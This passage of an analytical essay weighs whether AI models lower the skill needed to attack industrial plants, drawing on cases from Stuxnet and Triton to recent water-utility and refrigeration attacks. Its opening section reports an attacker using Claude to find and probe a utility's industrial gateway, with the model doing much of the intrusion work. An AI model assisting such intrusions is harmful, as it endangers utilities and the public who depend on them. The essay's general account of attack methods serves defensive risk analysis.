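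Both can be true because the first concerns how many people can do something and the second concerns what the most capable people can do. OT specialists have always been able to recognise an industrial gateway, so Claude added nothing to what the best attackers could achieve. But it enabled someone who apparently could not recognise a gateway to find one and try to get in.

IT attackers far outnumber OT attackers, as Dragos points out, so even slight help could bring many new intruders to the edge of industrial networks if it reached all of them. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from WaterISAC, the American water sector's security information-sharing body, draws the same conclusion, but it relies on Dragos and so is not independent evidence. The argument is sound for finding and approaching OT. It would extend to damaging a plant only if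 models were similarly helpful with the later layers, where Dragos had nothing to observe.

Claude recognised one product and judged it important, which is a small part of OT knowledge, so "the AI provided it" is also too broad. Dragos is more careful in its longer account, where it says the attacker "did not demonstrate" meaningful knowledge of OT. An attacker who knew a little about water systems and never mentioned it to Claude would have left much the same files. Still, the attacker gave up after two rounds of guessing and returned to data theft, which suggests little interest in the plant.

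Nobody knows what this person would have done without AI. The attacker might have overlooked the gateway, in which case Claude created a threat to the plant that would not otherwise have existed. Alternatively, a competent intruder might have recognised the gateway and left it alone because there was no money in it, in which case Claude's advice took up some of the attacker's time and gave defenders something to detect. Without Claude, the attacker might also never have got into the utility's office network. Claude did so much of the technical work that it is impossible to tell from the files how skilled the human was, and the case may not involve a network-skilled attacker.

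Later activity in the region gives some reason to doubt the attackers' skill. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, studied a campaign that continued into June 2026 and affected water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, and discussed it alongside the one Gambit had uncovered. In an April intrusion, the attackers repeatedly failed to copy sensitive files before succeeding by trial and error, apparently with scripts from a language model. They also left their AI chat interface open to the public internet. Unit 42 describes data theft but no access to plant controls. If the same people were at work in Monterrey, which is uncertain, AI was making up for weak IT skills as well as ignorance of OT.

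Monterrey is also a poor example of AI teaching an attacker, because Claude did the work itself and the attacker may have finished the campaign knowing no more about industrial gateways than before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves, caught using Claude, who similarly set a general goal and left the details to the model, often without understanding the systems they were in. Anthropic concludes that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet, because AI makes unusual configurations easy to understand. As Claude's maker, Anthropic had an unusually direct view of what these attackers asked for.

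The report's evidence comes from IT systems, however. Its cyber cases, which cover December 2025 to August 2026, involve espionage, extortion and stolen data, and none is an attack on an industrial control system. The closest is a break-in at an energy company, where the intruders claimed they could remotely control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and can see only what people do with its own models, so other attempts may have gone unreported. The attackers in these cases also used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos, on which the company found no malicious cyber activity.

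## The view that attackers seldom need the engineer

Many of the people who disrupt plants want money or attention, not the particular physical effect that people usually have in mind when they argue about whether AI can replace an engineer. Almost any stoppage will do, so on this view an attacker needs a way in and a motive but seldom needs to know how the plant works. AI matters mainly because it helps attackers get in faster.

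Hammer claims in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a personal blog post, that every confirmed cyber incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility came through an entry somebody had left open, such as a shared password or a forgotten remote login. That is hard to verify for every incident, but official accounts from the past three years include many such cases.

How far the view holds depends on how bad the outcome is. In a nuisance, staff lose a screen or remote control but the service continues. In an outage, the service or production line stops until staff restore the controls or take over by hand. Lasting damage, such as broken machinery, spoiled stock or injured people, remains after the computers are working again.

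### Stopping a plant from the office

Waterfall's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 deliberate attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. A production delay qualifies as a physical consequence, even if the attackers never touched any OT. Most of the cases were ransomware, in which criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. An attack counts, for example, if it locks the computers that handle a factory's orders and the production line stops.

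Nobody knows how many of the 57 resulted from IT disruption, because 65% of the public reports did not explain how the attack affected operations, and the team has stopped tracking the figure. In earlier years, attackers compromised OT in roughly 30% of cases. In another 30%, owners shut the plant down as a precaution, and in another 30%, the attack disabled an IT system that the plant depended on. The remaining 10% resulted from attacks on suppliers or customers. In about 70% of those earlier cases, then, the stoppage did not depend on attackers reaching the victim's control equipment.

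An attacker may need to know very little about a plant to stop it. In one of the 2025 cases, attackers needed no knowledge of meat packing to disrupt meat plants. They twice sent floods of junk traffic to the systems Russia uses to track animal products. Some plants switched to printed certificates and carried on, but many others stopped for days because they had automated too much to go back to paper.

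Ginter and colleagues attribute most of the fall in 2025 to a lull in ransomware, and expect the numbers to rise again as the criminal market recovers. This supports the view that motive and opportunity determine how often plants stop. But ransomware gangs mostly aren't trying to affect a physical process, so their record is weak evidence of what an attacker who was trying to would need to know.

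The report attributes 14 of the year's attacks to governments and hacktivists, twice as many as in 2024. Some did not involve plants, such as the GPS jamming that ran a container ship aground. Others were crude attacks on industrial sites. Hacktivists used controls reachable from the internet to open the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and to stop a small Polish hydroelectric plant.

### Controllers that anyone could reach

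American water utilities have had the most trouble of this kind. Starting in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 controllers, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and six other agencies. The attackers exploited default or missing passwords, according to research by the security company Securin cited in TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*.

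The FBI and its partners say an Iranian-affiliated group has again been disrupting controllers at water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026. The group used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to poorly secured controllers. In a few cases, this interrupted operations and cost the victims money.

A larger wave of attacks followed in late July. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days, and nine in Michigan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted more than 100 facilities in at least 12 states, according to the Vietnamese news report *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ* from Báo Mới. Officials suspected Iran but had not formally attributed the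 attacks when WaterWorld reported on them.

The attackers changed passwords and network addresses to lock operators out of their controllers, according to a CISA notice quoted in *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026) by the Atlanta newspaper AJC. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said that most of the affected systems had no password, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

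Locking someone out of a controller takes no knowledge of what the pump behind it does. The lockouts were a nuisance in Plymouth and South St. Paul, Minnesota, where staff kept the water running by hand. In Braham, Minnesota, the well and treatment plant shut down until operators restored them. The water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, which has 300,000 customers, lost pressure and told people to boil their water. Service returned within hours, and the authority had not confirmed that anyone had tampered with its controllers. The attackers would have had to study each utility to predict which towns would lose water, but they could try them all if they did not care which.

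### The attack on Polish energy sites

The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 took much more skill, but mostly skill with networks. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attack to arson because its only purpose was destruction. The intruders disabled equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms, often by logging in with default passwords. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The intruders also spent months inside the network of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They then tried to erase its data, but security software blocked them.

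CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers got further at a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. They reached it from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with remote sites, and got in through a device that still had its default password. After a week of looking around, they stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them. The steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Plant staff first blamed the stoppage on a mistake by contractors who were doing maintenance at the time.

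Stopping a controller usually stops whatever it runs, so the intruders did not have to predict how the turbine would behave. They needed patience, strong network skills and some familiarity with industrial devices to cause the outage, but they had no obvious need to understand the plant's physical process.

The attack on the wind and solar farms fits this view less well. The attackers clearly meant harm, and CERT Polska thinks they had enough access to disrupt the farms, yet the farms kept generating. If the attackers did not know how to disrupt them, a lack of engineering knowledge did limit the attack. But Ginter and colleagues note that Dragos attributes the attack to ELECTRUM, the group behind earlier power cuts in Ukraine, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation. The attackers may have been content to wreck the equipment they could reach.

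### What AI added

The strongest official evidence that AI is speeding up access is an advisory that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued on 19 August 2026 about AI-written tools for Siemens controllers. The agencies name no victim, but they say the attackers were refining their techniques against particular controller models and reading data from controllers to learn about the plants before trying to change anything. The agencies thought the attackers were "likely" preparing for later disruption.

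AI's contribution also remains largely unproved. The agencies do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. The free code the attackers used already handled communication with the controllers, so much of the difficult work had been done before any model was involved. AI may have provided specialist knowledge the attackers lacked, or it may have saved a competent programmer a few days.

The agencies mainly recommend listing the controllers, patching them, taking them off the internet and tightening access, which would be good advice whether a person or an AI wrote the scripts. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, says AI makes attacks easier and the problem more urgent, but the real lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems.

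The evidence that attackers can do without engineers is stronger than the evidence that AI is speeding up their access. AI can speed up little when a controller has no password, and commercial scanning services already help people find exposed devices. AI could help more if attackers want to write tools that work on many makes of controller, or to get into plants that have fixed the obvious weaknesses, but many plants have not fixed them. TechRadar reports that Securin found 791 controllers of a single model still reachable online on 17 November, months after the July attacks.

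### Where process knowledge starts to matter

The attackers in these cases needed little or no understanding of the industrial process to cause nuisances and outages. For outcomes like these, there may be no knowledge gap for AI to close. Attackers might still need engineering advice to cause an outage at a plant with good backups and well-rehearsed manual procedures, or to keep a plant down after its staff respond.

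Attackers can sometimes do even lasting damage by knowing about a plant's control devices, without understanding the water or steam those devices control. In Poland, the intruders corrupted the internal software of some control devices, and SecurityWeek reports that some of the equipment was permanently damaged. Ginter and colleagues point out that many plants use devices so old that nobody sells replacements. If an attack destroyed more of these devices than a plant could replace from its spares, the plant could be out of action for weeks or months while engineers installed and tested a modern system.

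Some processes are also so familiar that everyone roughly understands them. Anyone can predict, for example, that food will spoil in a warm freezer. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reports that five US agencies warned in November 2026 about attacks on the controllers of supermarket freezers and cold stores. Intruders could make the units heat continuously, ruining the stock and possibly starting a fire. European authorities have reported incidents with refrigeration systems in several countries since 11 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. The US Defense Department was also treating freezer failures at military shops in August as suspected hacking, though their cause was still unconfirmed.

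Damaging a pump or a boiler is usually harder, because the attacker has to get past the protections engineers have put around it. The clearest sign that attackers are working on this comes from the Iranian-linked campaign. At one American victim, the FBI found that the attackers had loaded an altered program onto a controller. The program kept the logic that ran the downstream equipment, but new instructions overrode the ones that held the process within safe limits. The FBI and CISA also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without operators knowing.

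Whoever made those changes had to work out which parts of the program kept the plant safe. That may have taken an engineer, or the program's labels may have made it fairly obvious. A language model could plausibly help a network specialist with this kind of task by explaining a stolen control program, though the FBI does not report that AI played any part. The FBI also does not report broken machinery or injuries as a result, so it is unclear whether the attackers understood the process well enough to cause them.

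IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises the research behind Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months building up a changing fleet of rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software, which gave the group time to learn. In late 2023, it was leaving political messages on operators' screens, but its recent attacks interfered with the logic that governs physical processes. These attacks needed no custom malware, which fits the view that simple methods are enough. But a group that only wanted to lock people out of controllers would hardly have needed to prepare for so long, and the change in its methods suggests that its knowledge of industrial equipment grew with its ambitions.

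Whether AI can supply plant knowledge therefore matters most for attackers who want to defeat a plant's protections and cause lasting harm to machinery or people.

### Rare disasters and repeated stoppages

Someone who thinks engineering knowledge is the important limit can accept nearly all of this and reply that the few attackers who do need that knowledge are the ones to worry about. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so a rare disaster can outweigh many small incidents. Suppose crude attacks cause 100 outages a year at $1 million each, and a severe attack costing $10 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. Each kind of attack then contributes $100 million a year to the expected loss. If AI doubled the chance of the severe attack by supplying plant knowledge, it would add as much expected harm as doubling the number of outages.

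These figures are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. Severe attacks have been too rare for anyone to estimate their probability with much confidence, and the answer depends heavily on that estimate. Still, a count dominated by ransomware is not enough to determine how much the knowledge gap matters.

However, outages can also be expensive. An apparent ransomware attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month in 2025. Ginter and colleagues put the total cost to the British economy at about $2.5 billion. That is within the range they give for Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and did draw on engineers.

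The harm also depends on who relies on the plant. "No water means no hospital in two to four hours," Corman told CBS News, warning that a loss of pressure could become a mass casualty event for a hospital. That did not happen in July, when utilities regained control quickly, so his statement remains a warning about what a crude attack could do where a hospital depends on the plant.

Repeated attacks could also make it hard to sustain the manual operation that limited the harm in July. A utility with few employees and remote pumping stations might be able to run everything by hand for a weekend but would struggle to do so for a month.

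## Who took part in past attacks on industrial plants

Concern about AI advice rests largely on the belief that the most serious attacks on plants needed engineers. If so, a model that can do part of an engineer's work could put such attacks within reach of many more people. It would not have that effect if the attackers had managed without engineers.

Few cases bear on the question. Unit 42's *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In* counted FrostyGoop, which was used in the Ukrainian heating attack, as only the ninth publicly reported piece of malware built to attack operational technology (OT). In most of the well-known cases, the attackers are unidentified or have been charged but never appeared in court, so outsiders use their code and its effects to infer what they knew.

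### The contractor at Maroochy Shire

In early 2000, Vitek Boden attacked sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, a council area in Queensland, Australia. He had been a site supervisor for the contractor that installed the stations' radio-controlled equipment. He had left that job, and the council had turned him down for another. The attacks stopped pumps that should have been running and kept alarms from reaching the control centre. Around 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel. In April police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop and radio equipment that could communicate with the stations. In 2001 a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

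The evidence about the attacker is stronger here than in any later case, because a court tested it, but it is less useful for judging whether the attack needed an engineer. Boden knew the site, had the equipment and software of his old trade, and hardly had to break into anything. But the physical effect was easy to foresee, since sewage keeps arriving when a pump stops and eventually spills. A stranger would have lacked a way to communicate with the stations and knowledge of how that system fitted together, and advice about sewage would not have made up for either.

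### Stuxnet and the test centrifuges

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. No government has admitted making it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) combined an analysis of the code with footage from inside the plant to work out what Stuxnet's makers were trying to do.

Langner, a German specialist in industrial security, found two attack routines in Stuxnet. The later one interfered with the centrifuges' speed. The earlier one, about ten times as complex, interfered with their gas pressure by taking over a protection system that Langner considered unique to Natanz. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that kept breaking, so its engineers had devised a way to isolate failed machines and relieve the resulting pressure while the others kept running. Langner suspects that they designed the fine pressure control between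 2003 and 2006. Whoever planned the earlier routine knew about this workaround and understood how much the plant depended on it. They could not have learned about it from general engineering training, because no textbook described it.

Accounts of how the attackers learned this come mostly from anonymous officials and experts. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, New York Times, 2011) reported that Israel had tested Stuxnet at its Dimona nuclear complex, where it had run centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied data about Natanz. If both accounts are right, the attackers had engineers, a spy and working centrifuges like the target's. Stuxnet's code is good evidence that they understood the plant, but it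 cannot confirm where they tested the worm.

How much damage the worm did is less certain than how it was designed. Broad and colleagues wrote that it appeared to have wiped out about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and that the trouble international inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Nobody has shown publicly that the earlier routine, which had the most elaborate engineering, broke anything.

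### The Ukrainian power cuts

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for up to six hours. They had spent months in the companies' networks, and they opened circuit breakers through the operators' own control software. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway analysed the attack in 2016 for the SANS Institute and the American grid's information-sharing centre. They thought the attackers' strongest skill was patient reconnaissance followed by a coordinated strike on several sites. The attackers also corrupted the internal software of communication devices at substations, which made it harder to restore control remotely. The analysts thought the attackers had probably tested this on their own equipment. Utility staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

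A person doesn't need to be a power engineer to predict that opening a breaker cuts off supply. The attackers needed to know the control software and which substations it controlled, and they had months of access to the networks to learn both. An engineer may have helped them, but the result did not obviously depend on that help.

The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for about an hour. This time the malware, called Industroyer, could itself send commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers also tried to disable protective equipment, so that the grid might suffer physical damage when operators hurried to restore power. The plan failed because of a programming error, but such a plan requires someone who understands how grids fail and what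 operators do under pressure.

In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks and several other operations. The indictment describes people who wrote malware and sent deceptive emails, and it identifies no power engineer. But prosecutors charge the people they can identify, and they could easily have missed an adviser on the grid. The best evidence for such an adviser is Slowik's reconstruction of what the attackers intended, which is plausible, but the plan it describes never worked.

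### Triton and the institute in Moscow

In 2017, attackers used Triton, the first known malware to target a safety system, against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They apparently meant to leave the safety controllers unable to act in an emergency while the plant seemed to be running normally. Instead, the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down in June and again in August. Staff took the first shutdown for an equipment failure, and investigators found the intruders only after the second.

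In 2018 the security company FireEye linked the Triton attack to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state institute in Moscow. Its evidence included an internet address registered to the institute and traces of a person there who had tested malware. FireEye also noted that the institute had departments working on critical infrastructure and industrial equipment, so the attackers could have consulted experts within their own organisation. This makes it fairly likely that an engineer helped, but nobody has shown that those departments took part.

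The US indictment, made public in March 2022, names one man, Evgeny Gladkikh, whom it describes as a computer programmer at the institute. It alleges that he worked with unnamed others, and that in 2018 he researched similar US refineries and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. He has not stood trial.

Triton required deep knowledge of one make of safety controller, whose communication protocol was not public. The attack is much weaker evidence that the attackers understood petrochemicals. Disabling a safety system does no harm until something else in the plant goes wrong, and investigators have published no attack code that would make the process itself dangerous. The attackers may have had a process engineer ready for that stage, or they may not yet have found one. The state institute behind the attack employed engineers but still made a mistake in handling the controllers,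 which exposed the intrusion.

### Sabotage inside the calculations

Of these cases, fast16 required the most specialised knowledge, though this malware targeted calculation software rather than a plant. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk of the security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) explains that it altered the results of high-precision calculation software while the software was running, so engineers would have received wrong answers with no sign of tampering. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that attackers used it in 2005 and that SentinelOne found evidence of a possible American origin. A leaked set of US National Security Agency tools mentions it by name.

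SentinelOne first linked fast16 to three engineering programs, one of them for modelling water flow. The security company Symantec then found that it acted only on simulations of explosions and of very dense materials under extreme compression, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026). Symantec concluded that fast16's makers had unprecedented expertise in nuclear physics and in modelling nuclear explosions.

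Somebody who understood weapons research must have chosen those conditions, because a programmer without that knowledge would have had no reason to. This is about the strongest inference from code to expertise in the record, though a physicist could have specified the conditions in a written brief and never met the programmers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, thinks the attackers used fast16, because they kept adapting it to new versions of the software it targeted. Nobody knows whether it delayed anyone's research.

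### A wrecked refrigeration system and an unfinished weapon

In May 2026, engineers went to an Israeli food plant whose cold rooms were warming up. They expected a mechanical failure but found that an intruder had reprogrammed the refrigeration controllers. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* relays the findings of Profero, the security company that investigated. Profero blamed Cyber Isnaad Front, which it regards as a front for the Iranian state.

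The plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruder changed only settings and limits, and engineers had it working again the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also wiped the controller's configuration and left the valves in a state that destroyed three compressors and vented the refrigerant. Engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel before they could rebuild the configuration. The intruder also changed the login details, which locked out the people who might have stopped the damage. The intruder did all this without putting malware on the controllers.

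ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants, did no known damage. Darktrace found that a mistake in its check of the victim's location makes it delete itself instead of attacking. The malware contains partly working code for one industrial protocol and incomplete code for two others. Even if it had not deleted itself, its function for raising chlorine levels would only have added a block of text to a configuration file.

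Kaspersky ICS CERT reviewed both cases in August 2026. It credits the food plant's attackers with "a considerable understanding" of how industrial refrigeration works and where its safety is weak, and it attributes ZionSiphon's condition to its developers' carelessness and immaturity. It also praises the expertise behind fast16 and Stuxnet and contrasts their makers with today's many clumsy attackers. Help Net Security drew on this review but went further, attributing the whole difference between the food plant and ZionSiphon outcomes to domain knowledge.

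The intruder at the food plant changed safety limits and alarm thresholds together with the operating settings, which suggests they expected the protections to interfere. But wiping a whole configuration is crude, and the same intruder got very different results from two systems in one building, so some of the destruction could have been luck.

The comparison with ZionSiphon is much weaker, because the two attackers differed in more than their understanding of machinery. The intruder at the food plant was inside the network and could read the real settings before changing them. ZionSiphon's developers wrote a program to act by itself at plants they had apparently never entered. They may also have been in a hurry. The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) notes that the file first appeared on 29 June 2025, five days after a war between Israel and Iran ended. DomainTools'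 *Threat Intelligence Report* suggests that ZionSiphon may have been partly propaganda. It contains political messages about attacking Israeli population centres, and a program meant to frighten people does not have to work. The developers might therefore have failed for lack of engineering knowledge, access, time or interest in making it work, and we can't tell which from the code.

| Case | Network skill | Engineering skill | Source of the engineering skill | Result |
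|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Little needed | Close familiarity with the stations' controls | Former job with the installer (established in court) | Sewage spills |
| fast16, 2005 | High | Physics of nuclear explosions | Unknown, probably state specialists | Unknown |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | High | Centrifuges and the protection system at Natanz | Reportedly test centrifuges and a spy | Probably broken centrifuges, number uncertain |
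| Ukraine, 2015 | High | Control software and basic grid operation | Probably months of reconnaissance and some test devices | Power cuts of up to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | High | Grid protocols and, on Slowik's reading, grid protection | Unknown | Blackout of about an hour, with no lasting damage |
| Triton, 2017 | High | One make of safety controller, with process knowledge unproven | Probably a state research institute | Two emergency shutdowns |
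| Israeli food plant, 2026 | Enough to reach the controllers | Apparently industrial refrigeration | Unknown | Three compressors destroyed |
| ZionSiphon, first seen 2025 | Weak | Little sign of any | Possibly a language model | No known damage |

### Working backwards from the damage

Investigators can tell from code and wreckage that a team had certain knowledge, but rarely who on the team had it. A programmer who has spent two years on one controller may know more about it than most engineers do. Reports about the people involved also leave this open. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) says that the cyber units of Iran's Revolutionary Guard often employ young engineers and software developers, but not whether any of them has ever worked in a plant.

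Some attackers may have learned what they needed through desk research. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* describes leaked documents, allegedly from a team inside one of those Iranian units, that record research on ships' ballast pumps and on fuel pumps from late 2020 onwards. If the documents are genuine, the team was studying unfamiliar machinery before today's chatbots existed. A language model could speed up this slow work considerably.

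Outside experts tend to assume that an impressive attack required inside help. After attackers disrupted an Iranian steel maker in 2022 and published a video of molten steel spewing from a machine, Omree Wechsler of Tel Aviv University argued that attacking such systems would probably have required intelligence from inside the company, according to CCDCOE's *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, an entry in a NATO-accredited research centre's legal database. Wechsler may well be right, but he inferred the inside help from the difficulty of the attack, so his view is not independent evidence that the attack was difficult.

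Unreported failures are a bigger problem. Suppose that ten teams with engineers attack plants and two succeed, while a hundred teams without engineers try and two succeed. Someone who sees only the four successes would conclude that engineers make no difference, although they raise the success rate tenfold. The record can also overstate the value of engineers, if crude attacks that break something are mistaken for ordinary equipment failures. If Triton's makers had stopped after the first shutdown, the plant might never have known about them. And fast16 stayed out of public view for two decades, so the most competent teams may be missing from the record as well.

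States might also have used engineers for reasons that other attackers do not share. Stuxnet's makers seem to have wanted damage that Iran would mistake for the usual unreliability of its centrifuges, which is much harder to arrange than damage alone. Attackers who do not care about concealment have caused damage with less expertise. The US-led advisory *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Attacks* says that groups it ranks as less sophisticated have caused some physical damage, and Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) mentions a cyber incident in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a main pipeline. The same overview also mentions the Polish schoolboy who derailed trams. He was a 14-year-old in Łódź who built a device to switch the points in 2008 and injured a dozen people.

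Engineering knowledge did not guarantee success either. Programming errors undid Triton and, if Slowik is right, the destructive part of the 2016 Ukrainian attack. Stuxnet and fast16 give good support to the narrow claim that covert, precisely targeted sabotage has drawn on specialists in the process under attack. The claim does not hold for lasting damage in general, and the public evidence on the cases in between is too thin to judge.

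### Advice and test plants

In attacks where engineers took part, part of their contribution was advice. They could explain how a process fails, which protection matters most, what a stolen drawing means and what an operator would notice. A language model can attempt to give the same advice, but it can't supply the physical equipment engineers also worked with, such as spare controllers and, at Dimona, perhaps a hall of centrifuges.

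A model could replace more of the advice when the underlying knowledge has been published. Refrigeration has manuals and training courses, so a model could plausibly have told the intruder at the food plant what would wreck a compressor. Textbooks also cover grid protection. But the protection system at Natanz was secret and improvised, so a model could have explained it only to someone who already had the drawings. The knowledge behind fast16 came from weapons research, where governments keep the important parts classified.

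Test equipment varies just as widely in price. Investigators told the New York Times in 2018 that the components of the safety system Triton attacked were for sale on eBay for about $40,000. A criminal gang could afford that, but almost no one except a government could afford a set of working uranium centrifuges. Skipping the tests saves money but raises the risk of the kind of mistake that exposed Triton, even though its makers presumably did test.

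Langner argued in 2013 that attacks like Stuxnet on other targets would not need a state's resources. In a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*, he wrote that experts would still have to design the attack but could package it as software, and the skill its users needed would then "drop dramatically". A language model likewise gives unskilled people access to expertise. But an expert can test a packaged tool on real equipment before passing it on, whereas a model's advice about an unfamiliar plant is new each time and untested. Packaged tools also work only where plants are alike.

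Some of the help in past cases consisted of facts about the target rather than engineering advice or equipment. The Dutch agent at Natanz reportedly supplied such facts. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan used radio equipment bought online to halt four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. Police found that an accomplice had provided some of the railway's radio parameters, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT. A model could not have supplied those values, and the student did not need an engineer to explain them.

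Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to soon close the gap between today's clumsy attackers and the specialists of the past. That is most believable for targets such as refrigeration, where attackers mainly lacked advice and a failed attempt sets them back little. Attackers spoiled food at 700 French supermarkets in October, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Gil Messing of the security company Check Point called the attack not very sophisticated in a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. An attacker with hundreds of similar targets can practise on the first few and correct the AI model's mistakes along the way, which someone attacking a single refinery can't do.

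## What the shortage of industrial security staff shows

If serious attacks on plants require both network skill and plant knowledge, it matters how many people have both. Nobody has counted them. The best available evidence is that plant owners and governments have spent years trying to hire such people as defenders and mostly say they cannot find enough.

### What employers report

Every year, the SANS Institute surveys people who work in industrial security. Of the more than 530 respondents in *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024), about 53% had worked in the field for five years or less. Half said that IT staff did not understand what OT needs to run, and 46% named a labour shortage. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that 45% of 330 respondents thought IT security staff understood and respected the limits within which OT has to operate.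 Respondents ticked statements on a list, so the other 55% did not necessarily disagree.

For the 2026 survey, SANS questioned 696 practitioners. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, and just 5% reported no such dependence. Only 15% said they could safely run their critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, and another 40% did not know whether they could. Running a plant by hand depends partly on having people who know it well enough to work without the screens. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), Christopher says most of the industry has not worked out "who holds the knowledge that is not written down".

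Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a survey that asked about the combination of skills more directly. In April, just over 100 people involved in IT and cybersecurity decisions in the US government were asked for the two biggest obstacles to introducing "zero trust" in OT. Zero trust means checking every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network. A shortage of staff with both OT and cybersecurity expertise came third, at 37%, behind old equipment (56%) and responsibility split between IT, OT and outside operators (44%).

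The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a staff shortage at CISA, the agency that is supposed to help plant owners. GAO's *Improvements Needed in Addressing Risks to Operational Technology* (2024) reports that CISA had four federal employees and five contractors to hunt for intruders in OT and respond to attacks. CISA officials said this was too few to handle significant attacks in several places at once. Between 2019 and May 2023, the agency met 125 of 572 requests to review the design of an OT network. It had not determined which OT skills it needed or how many people should have them. In August 2024 its parent department reported hiring several OT specialists, but GAO kept its recommendation on OT staffing open.

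None of these surveys tested anyone's skill. The experience figure is easy to misread because it counts years in industrial cybersecurity, not years in a plant. An engineer who moved into security last year after 25 years at refineries would count as a newcomer. The 36% of respondents in the same 2024 survey who were responsible for both IT and OT security were not necessarily good at both, and only about 12% of respondents worked on industrial security full time. SANS also sells training, so it has an interest in finding that people need more of it. Still, the surveys and the GAO audit come from different organisations and reach similar conclusions, so they are unlikely to all be wrong that people with both skills are uncommon.

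### Crossing from IT to OT

Few people have been able to learn both trades at university. Ley's *Creating a Community of Practice for Workforce Development in Industrial Cybersecurity* (winter 2021–22) cites a Purdue University report that found only one American degree programme devoted to industrial cybersecurity. An earlier study from Idaho National Laboratory, *Creating Cybersecurity Professionals of the Future*, says most new hires needed extensive training before they could do normal work.

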